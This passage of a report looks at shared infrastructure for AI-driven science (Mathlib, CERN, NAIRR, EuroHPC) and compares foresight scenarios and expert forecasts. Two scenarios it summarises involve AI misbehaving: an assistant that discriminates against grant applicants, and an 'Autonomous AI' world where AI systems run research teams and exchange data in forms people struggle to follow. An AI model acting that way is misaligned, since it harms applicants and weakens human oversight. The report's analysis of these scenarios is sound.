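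Few other fields have a public archive good enough for a company to exploit. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?* recommends funding AI-ready datasets and shared tests. Channing and Ghosh attribute part of the shortage to universities giving little credit for building datasets when they hire and promote people.

### How Lean's community checks and curates proofs

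Lean began at Microsoft Research in 2013. A nonprofit now develops it, funded mainly by philanthropists. Volunteers built Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and proved theorems, which had grown to about two million lines by late 2025. Anyone may use the library or propose an addition.

A computer checks every proof submitted to Mathlib and rejects any with a gap, whoever wrote it. Reviewers then check whether the addition is general enough, avoids duplication and fits with the rest of the library, and a maintainer has to approve it.

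AI companies depend heavily on this work. They train models on Mathlib and write new proofs using its definitions, so a theorem about prime numbers means the same thing to everyone. This helps explain how the community could certify Anthropic's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day without reading all of it. People only had to run the checks, confirm that the final statement was the Riemann hypothesis, and make sure the proof did not rely on any unproved assumptions.

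Adding such a proof to the library, however, would mean reviewing more than eight times as many lines as Mathlib contained in 2025. If 30 reviewers each reviewed 1,000 lines a day, they would need 567 working days, or more than two years. Companies can therefore get the community's verdict almost free, but they could overwhelm its reviewers if they expected it to maintain everything they produce. Paying for reviewers would help, provided the maintainers still chose what to accept.

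### Why computers get crowded and libraries usually don't

A shared file can improve as more people read it, because somebody is more likely to notice a mistake, and one correction helps every user. Suppose each user has a 1% chance of noticing a particular error in a year. The chance that at least one of them finds it that year is about 10% with ten users and over 99% with 500.

On a shared computer, every new job makes others wait. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with jobs arriving at random for one machine,

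average wait = average job length × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of time the machine is busy. If jobs take a day on average, the wait is one day when the machine is busy half the time, nine days at 90% and 19 days at 95%. Large clusters run many jobs at once, so their waits are shorter, but they also rise steeply near full use. A funder who wants every chip busy is therefore also choosing long queues.

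Mathlib has both properties. Its theorems gain from more readers, but its reviewers have a queue like any computer's.

### CERN and its member states

CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, has 25 member states. They pay in proportion to national income, more than a billion Swiss francs a year in total, and each has one vote on the governing council. CERN's founding treaty excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. Universities join large collaborations that build the detectors and analyse the data.

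Companies mostly build parts for CERN, and few have any use for collider time. A collider is therefore easier to share than AI chips, which companies in every member country would also want. CERN has also used the same 27-kilometre tunnel since 1989, so members do not have to replace the whole investment every few years.

Politics affected access despite shared ownership. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the council ended its cooperation agreements with Russia in November 2024, though it kept its agreement with an international institute near Moscow. Hundreds of scientists at Russian institutions lost access, including some whose groups had helped build the detectors.

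### Public computing in the United States and Europe

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024, pools publicly funded computers with services that companies donate. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure (Government Executive, 2026). NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). This $7 million a year is for coordinating suppliers, running a website where researchers apply, and training users, not for buying chips. The pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

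NAIRR's rules resemble those of a commons. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains that users must work in the United States, finish within 12 months and make their research products openly available. At least two reviewers read each proposal, and then a committee with a representative from every supplier, including the companies, matches the successful proposals to machines. Applicants who want only government machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies. This is a sensible protection for anyone who shares Mestre's worry about revealing ideas to an AI developer.

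Here the commons depends on companies. NSF counts more than 25 private partners. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "On Pause". Donors can pause their contributions at any time, so a research team cannot plan several years of work around them.

From the start, researchers requested more resources than NAIRR had. The NSF director at the time said reviewers had approved 50 projects but there were resources for only 35 (FedScoop, *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*). Slides from the NAIRR Pilot showed more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects by about March 2025. The Department of Energy's INCITE programme, which awards 60% of the time on the department's leading supercomputers, is also oversubscribed. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026) reported 143 proposals and 75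 awards for 2026. Unlike NAIRR, INCITE accepts applicants from anywhere in the world.

| Programme | Asked for or approved | Received resources | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, first round (2024) | 50 projects passed review | 35 | 1.4 |
| NAIRR, to about March 2025 | Over 600 requests | 350 | 1.7 |
| INCITE, 2026 | 143 proposals | 75 | 1.9 |

These ratios compare numbers of projects, not hours of computing, and a successful team may get less time than it wanted. Some rejected proposals were probably weak, and some NAIRR proposals may still have been under review. But the figures leave out scientists who never applied because they expected to fail or needed far more than any programme offers. *The NAIRR Pilot*, an early estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put the pilot's capacity at roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Nineteen protein-design runs like Anthropic's,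 at about 260 chips each, would have filled it. The computing the pilot gave to AI projects could have trained GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4.

Europe has a larger shared system. The EU and participating countries fund supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. By December 2025, it had awarded more than 145 million node-hours over five years (EuroHPC JU, 2025). A node is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer. INCITE's applicants requested almost as many node-hours for 2026 alone, though nodes differ in power.

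Researchers have some control over who gets time on European supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *The Access Resource Committee Bureau holds inaugural meeting* (2026) describes a committee of 91 experts, appointed in August, who assess the peer reviews and help to set priorities, acting independently of their employers and governments. European organisations can apply for time to do open research if they make the results available, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*.

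The waiting time depends on the size of the project. The AI-for-science scheme gives successful applicants six months of access, starting within a month of the deadline, and awards time in the order applications arrive. EuroHPC JU (2025) warns applicants that high demand may make some machines unavailable. The largest projects, which EuroHPC JU ranks by quality, get a year of access but may wait six months for it. Awarding time in order of arrival is faster than ranking but favours groups with a proposal ready, while ranking may favour those with a strong record.

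By mid-2025, AI had used over half of the computing on LUMI, one of the system's largest machines, which had nearly 7,000 users (LUMI, 2025). JUPITER, in Germany, is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, and a second machine of its class should arrive in France in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

### Ostrom's principles in a strong case and a weak one

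The Protein Data Bank fits most of Ostrom's design principles. NAIRR fits some, but its users have little power over what it contains.

| Principle | Protein Data Bank | NAIRR |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Experimental structures only; open to all readers | US-based users with an AI project or course |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Different standards for each experimental method | A committee matches each project to a machine |
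| Users help to change the rules | Structural biologists advise on standards | The new centre will set up a user forum |
| Monitoring | Checks on every entry, with a public report | Required progress reports |
| Graduated sanctions | Requests for correction, then a blocked paper | A 12-month limit, which applies to everyone |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Weak: fraud cases can take years | Applicants can submit a new proposal at any time |
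| Outside authorities support the group | Journals and funders back the deposit rule | Companies can pause donations, and Congress controls the budget |
| Nested layers | Regional centres share one archive | NSF plans state and regional hubs |

NAIRR is much younger, so some of its gaps may close. A user forum would give researchers a say but could not make a company resume a donation. A multi-year budget for public machines would stabilise NAIRR more than better rules would. The archive also needs steady funding, but far less, and other centres already hold copies in case one loses its grant.

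### Proposals for wider sharing

The Aspen Institute's *Building the Future of Science* (2026) is a policy playbook for governments, funders, universities, companies and scientific organisations. It draws on discussions with 47 people from seven countries. It treats access to computing, rules for data and public trust as connected problems, which is sensible because a university with plenty of chips still can't do much medical research without the right to use patients' records. Journals could change their standards of evidence on their own, but lasting access to computing needs somebody to commit money every year.

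Open Future, a European group that promotes digital commons, published Moore's plan for scholarly communities. Moore wants researchers to gain influence over publishers' AI through regulation, unions and editorial boards, while building their own open tools. Errors in automated indexing are one reason to want this. Moore cites research that found them in the subject tags of almost half the medical articles sampled, and an AI scientist that searches by those tags could miss relevant work. Most of the plan needs no treaty or new machine, but busy academics would have to organise, and editors who resign from a journal usually have to leave its name and reputation with the publisher.

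A "CERN for AI" would cost several times as much as CERN. The Centre for Future Generations estimated that its proposal would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, an average of at least €10 billion a year. National governments would have to agree on a host, a formula for contributions and rules for dangerous research. They would also have to decide whether companies could use the models, a question CERN has never faced on this scale.

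The EU is preparing to spend a similar total on up to seven "AI gigafactories", large computing centres that industry would lead. Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call to spur over EUR 30 billion* (2026) reports up to €10 billion in public money, and EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) projects more than €20 billion from private investors. The EU and member states would be the first big customers for computing time. Bidding opened in July and closed on 12 November. The winners are due to be chosen in early 2027 and should start operating within 18 months.

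This plan is easier to agree on than a jointly owned laboratory because private investors pay most of the cost and countries do not have to choose a common research programme. Most of the public money still depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which every member government and the European Parliament must approve. The centres would give European scientists more computing power under European law. Whether they worked as a commons would depend on the contracts, especially how much time they reserved for open research and whether scientists or the owners allocated it.

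## Scenario exercises and surveys about the future of research

Nobody can know who will allocate computing time at Europe's gigafactories in 2040. Publishers, libraries and governments that have to plan anyway often write *scenarios*, which are stories about several possible futures. Researchers also use surveys and expert forecasts to find out what people expect.

### How people build scenarios

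The organisers of a scenario exercise usually interview experts and review trends, then choose two important uncertainties. They use these as the axes of a grid, which gives four possible worlds, and write a story about each. The Association of Research Libraries (ARL) and the Coalition for Networked Information (CNI), which mainly represent North American institutions, used this method for *The ARL/CNI 2035 Scenarios* (2024), consulting more than 300 members. The axes were how much foresight goes into designing AI and how extensively society adapts to it. Each story follows an imaginary grant-maker, Alex Rutherford. In the bleakest one, she has shut down her AI assistant because it discriminated against applicants.

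A forecast gives the probability of an event, but a scenario only has to be plausible. *The Futures Toolkit*, a UK government guide, explains that forecasting models are built on a fixed view of how a system works, so they become less reliable as the world changes. Scenarios can include such changes, but their detail can make them seem more likely than they are. If a scenario depends on five independent developments, each with a 70% chance, the chance that all five will happen is only 17%.

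Two axes also leave a lot out. The Centre for Future Generations instead used nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether one AI developer is at least a year ahead of the rest. Its researchers discarded any of the 512 possible combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into about ten types. They left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse because they thought misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because they considered such futures unlikely. Counting the remaining scenarios to judge whether openness is safe would therefore give a biased answer.

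### Five exercises compared

In 2018, the academic publisher Elsevier and the polling company Ipsos MORI interviewed 56 experts, surveyed 2,055 researchers and held three workshops. Their report, *Research futures* (2019), presents three scenarios for 2029 based on this work. In "Brave open world", governments and charities require open publication on shared platforms. In "Tech titans", industry pays for much of the research and technology companies curate the results. In "Eastern ascendance", China leads in research and governments trade data for advantage.

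*3 scenarios for the future of research* (Bert, 2019) describes Elsevier scenarios that differ in how radically technology changes, how openly people share, and whether funders and countries agree. These three factors allow eight combinations, but Elsevier wrote only three scenarios. None combines closely aligned funders with closed research, although allied governments could well choose that.

The Humboldt Foundation, which brings foreign researchers to Germany, commissioned *The Future of Science 2035* from the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering. The institute used AI to scan scientific databases for trends and asked outside experts to assess them in a two-round *Delphi survey*, in which experts can revise their answers after seeing the group's. It also surveyed researchers in Germany who host the foundation's fellows.

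The European Commission's research department paid for the study *Researchers' Careers in 2040* (Gheorghiu, Andreescu and colleagues, 2026). The consultancy Visionary Analytics coordinated it, and the foresight group Institutul de Prospectiva developed the scenarios. The study describes the world its writers expect if present pressures continue, then a better one they would like Europe to build, instead of using a grid of scenarios.

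Staff at the Centre for Future Generations and a group of outside experts worked on the centre's scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. The scenarios cover advanced AI in general, mostly up to about 2029, and each has two possible endings.

| Exercise | Year | Concentrated | Commons-based | Fragmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier and Ipsos MORI | 2029 | Tech titans | Brave open world | Eastern ascendance |
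| ARL and CNI | 2035 | Technocratic AI | Democratizing AI | Divisive AI |
| Humboldt Foundation | 2035 | Regulated science, in part | Shared international responsibility | Geopolitical fragmentation |
| Gheorghiu and colleagues | 2040 | The expected world | Living Knowledge 2040 | No separate scenario |
| Centre for Future Generations | About 2029 | Big AI | Plateau, in its "bright winter" ending | A US–China race |

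Some of these matches are loose. "Regulated science" is about political pressure and self-censorship in universities, which need not put one body in control. "A bright winter" has cheap, widely available open models, but only because AI progress has levelled off by late 2026. In reality, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

In ARL and CNI's fourth story, "Autonomous AI", AI systems hold some of the power, so the story does not fit any of the three arrangements. The systems run some research teams and exchange data in forms that people find hard to follow. Such a world could have open archives and many competing laboratories, yet people would understand less and less of its discoveries.

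"Living Knowledge 2040" describes the most detailed commons. Europe builds its own AI as a public service, which outsiders can audit and challenge. Public bodies run computing and automated laboratories as utilities and allocate time by scientific priority, with separate access for paying customers. Curiosity-driven research gets a guaranteed share of computing and money. Gheorghiu and colleagues also propose sealed workspaces where companies can use public knowledge without revealing their plans. This could attract companies that would otherwise stay away, but it is unclear from the summary how much they must eventually share.

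### What the sponsors stand to gain

Each sponsor has an interest in how readers respond. Elsevier sells data and software as well as journals, and one of its executives said at the launch that the company needed the study for its own decisions. The report ends with Elsevier's plans and an invitation to work with the company. Digital Science, which sells research software, sponsored ARL and CNI's exercise, and one of the exercise's stated aims was to find valuable roles for libraries. The exercise was not purely promotional, since it included a future in which AI takes over many library jobs.

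The Humboldt Foundation's "Values" scenario treats academic freedom as a way to attract researchers, and the foundation benefits if Germany sees it that way. A public AI system for Europe would give the European Commission more to fund and oversee. Fear of a few dominant companies strengthens the case for the "CERN for AI" that the Centre for Future Generations proposes.

The stories also differ in how fairly they treat the arrangements. In "Democratizing AI", AI systems also become carbon neutral and the world meets the UN's development goals by 2030, so a reader cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from sharing AI. Elsevier's stories are more balanced. Its open world has less money for exploratory research, and an imaginary cancer researcher spends most of her day standardising data for publication. Its company-led world has better tools and better survival from pancreatic cancer,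 but scientists cannot get data they know exist.

Several drivers recur across the exercises:

- who controls AI systems, which matters in all five;
- rivalry between countries, especially the United States and China;
- how much research governments pay for and how much companies do;
- rules about sharing data and results;
- whether people can check what AI produces.

This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent studies would be. The organisers read much of the same literature, and the Centre for Future Generations exchanged criticism with other groups writing AI scenarios. They were also exposed to the same technology fashions. Elsevier expected virtual reality to help researchers work together in all three of its scenarios, and ARL and CNI treated Apple's Vision Pro headset as a step towards linking brains with computers.

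### How the 2019 scenarios have fared

Elsevier and Ipsos MORI listed "signposts", events that would suggest a scenario was coming true. The table scores some of these, along with other developments in the stories, as of December 2026. Three years remain, so those marked "not yet" may still happen.

| Development | Scenario | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies become a major source of published research | Tech titans | Yes, most visibly in mathematics |
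| Thousands of researchers petition companies for research data | Tech titans | Partly |
| AI reviews papers without human involvement | Tech titans | Not as the normal practice |
| Governments and charities unite against a flu pandemic | Brave open world | Yes in substance, but against a coronavirus |
| Preprints (papers posted before peer review) flourish | Brave open world | Yes |
| Journals publish only work linked to its data and code | Brave open world | Not yet |
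| East–West research partnerships become fewer | Eastern ascendance | Partly |
| Western researchers increasingly move to China | Eastern ascendance | Little sign of it in stated preferences |
| China sends people to Mars | Eastern ascendance | Not yet |

Elsevier's follow-up supports the result on preprints. *The future of research revealed* (Mulligan, 2022) reported that 67% of researchers considered preprints a valued source, up from 43% before the pandemic. In the same study, 58% were unwilling to read papers that AI had reviewed. *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code, which shows that journals have not made sharing a condition of every paper.

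It is harder to judge whether the petition signpost has been met. The Leiden Declaration has thousands of signatories and, as The Next Web reported, opposes companies training models on published papers without consent. But its main demands concern credit, disclosure and independence, whereas the signpost described researchers asking companies for all their data.

"Eastern ascendance" correctly predicted that governments would guard research more closely, but it was less accurate about where researchers would want to go. In Elsevier's 2025 survey, researchers considering a move most often named Canada, Germany and the United States. The scenario did anticipate some of the dissatisfaction in the West, since 40% of US researchers said they would consider leaving, up 16 percentage points from 2022. Only 13% of Chinese researchers said the same, down 22 points.

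The largest omission was computing power, which was not among the study's 19 drivers of change. Governments now restrict exports of AI chips, and public programmes cannot meet demand for computing. The study also expected China to control the release of research for advantage, but Chinese companies became leading suppliers of open-weight models, a combination that crosses the study's categories.

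Even "Tech titans" underestimated AI. In that scenario, an imaginary professor in 2029 doubts that AI will ever make a really novel breakthrough. Researchers surveyed by Elsevier leaned the same way. When asked whether "the creative force driving forward new knowledge" in ten years would be researchers, technology or both equally, they most often chose researchers.

Each of the three scenarios fits a different development. "Tech titans" best describes AI-generated mathematics, "Brave open world" describes preprints, and "Eastern ascendance" describes the new national barriers. But Elsevier and Ipsos MORI allowed for any mixture of the three, so almost no outcome could have proved the set wrong. A future exercise would be easier to score if it gave each signpost a date, a measure and a probability.

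### What researchers say about access and trust

Elsevier's *Researcher of the Future* (2025) is the largest recent survey among these sources, with 3,234 responses to emailed invitations in August and September 2025. Elsevier weighted the responses by geography, which corrects for too many answers from one country but not for differences between people who reply to such emails and people who ignore them.

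According to *Elsevier's global survey of 3,000 researchers…* (2025), 58% used AI tools in their work, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 27% thought they had adequate training, and 32% saw good AI governance at their institution. The 58% includes anyone who uses a chatbot to summarise papers, even if they cannot use a frontier model or a large cluster.

The question closest to trust in companies was whether AI tools are ethically developed; 23% thought they were and 38% thought they were not. 22% considered the tools trustworthy and 39% considered them unreliable. Distrust of a tool is different from distrust of the company that owns it, since a scientist may think the company is honest but its model is unreliable, or the reverse.

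The share of researchers who said AI empowered them varied widely between countries: 64% in China, 25% in the United States and 24% in the United Kingdom. This could reflect differences in tools, career pressures or ways of answering survey questions. It suggests that a global average is a poor guide to how researchers in a particular country would react to more AI.

Elsevier also has a commercial interest in its survey's results. Of its respondents, 55% said they would have more confidence in a tool trained on high-quality peer-reviewed work, which Elsevier publishes and could sell access to. The respondents may well have answered sincerely, but the result is also useful to Elsevier as marketing.

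None of these answers shows who researchers expect to control AI-assisted science. The roughly 600 replies to the mathematicians' advisory group dealt more directly with company power, but they covered only one field.

### What experts forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Tetlock and Karger, 2025). The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests.

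In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. AI solved one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, about a year after they answered.

Events with a 10% chance do happen, so one surprise cannot show that the panel is badly calibrated. Some experts gave low figures because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, although the question was about solving a problem. Others made a substantive mistake by arguing that AI would need an entirely new design to solve such problems. Many of the more optimistic experts relied on Google DeepMind's statement that it was close to a solution, which sceptics tended to dismiss as company publicity.

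The panel expected slower change in medicine. Its median forecast was that drugs discovered with AI would make up 5% of sales of recently approved US drugs by 2030 and 25% by 2040. Superforecasters expected 45% by 2040, and the public expected 15%. Experts who gave low forecasts pointed to the length of clinical trials.

A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), pointed out that one LEAP question asked what percentage of panellists would later judge AI progress to have been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute, however, reported the answers as probabilities. A forecaster could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and still think rapid progress is impossible, because she expects those panellists to be wrong.

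Few forecasts address who will control AI. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts whether the US government would lead a project to build advanced AI. The participants looked at who had led earlier projects, such as the atomic bomb and the computer. Eleven people are too few to represent expert opinion. The forecast also leaves scientists' access open, since a government that builds an AI could give them generous access or none at all. LEAP has also asked when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model, as reported in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. This question is closer to the dispute over Fable 5, but it concerns a single decision rather than a lasting arrangement.

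### Looking beyond 2050

The five scenario exercises stop at 2040 or earlier. In *Demographic change*, Nadziak, Figiel and colleagues (2026) look ahead to 2050 by starting from population, which is easier to project than AI. They expect the number of people aged 21 to 26 in the EU to peak in 2035 and then fall by almost 2.5 million by 2050. Fewer young people could mean fewer new researchers, just as universities need people who can understand and check what AI produces. Their four scenarios include "Corporate Ascendancy" and "Splinters & Stratification", so company power and division appear here too.

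In response to a LEAP question reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Together, the two medians imply a roughly 40% chance of it happening by 2050, since the date applies only to the 80% of cases in which it happens. The forecast is about what AI can do and leaves open whether one company, a public body or several rival states would control it.

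An exercise that looked further ahead would need to study how arrangements change, as well as what each would be like. Suppose that in any decade a commons has a 10% chance of becoming concentrated, and a concentrated system has a 20% chance of becoming a commons again. After a century, a world that began as a commons would have about a 32% chance of being concentrated. If lock-in made concentration permanent, the chance would be about 65%. The two cases differ only in how easy it is to leave a concentrated system, and a scenario set in a single year cannot show that.

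The organisers would also need to track each research input separately. Useful measures include the share of advanced chips that public researchers can use, the delay before open-weight models match closed ones, and the share of discoveries that outsiders can check. Forecasters could assign probabilities to possible values of these measures in 2030, 2035 and 2040, and the organisers could revise the longer-term scenarios if the early forecasts proved wrong.

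Such a project would have to outlast most of its first participants. A group of universities or national academies on several continents could keep the records and score the forecasts, with money from funders that do not sell research tools or run AI programmes. The project would also need more participants from regions that the present exercises mostly discuss from outside. The Humboldt Foundation warns that sub-Saharan Africa could be caught between rival blocs, and researchers there may see choices that a panel in Europe or North America would miss.
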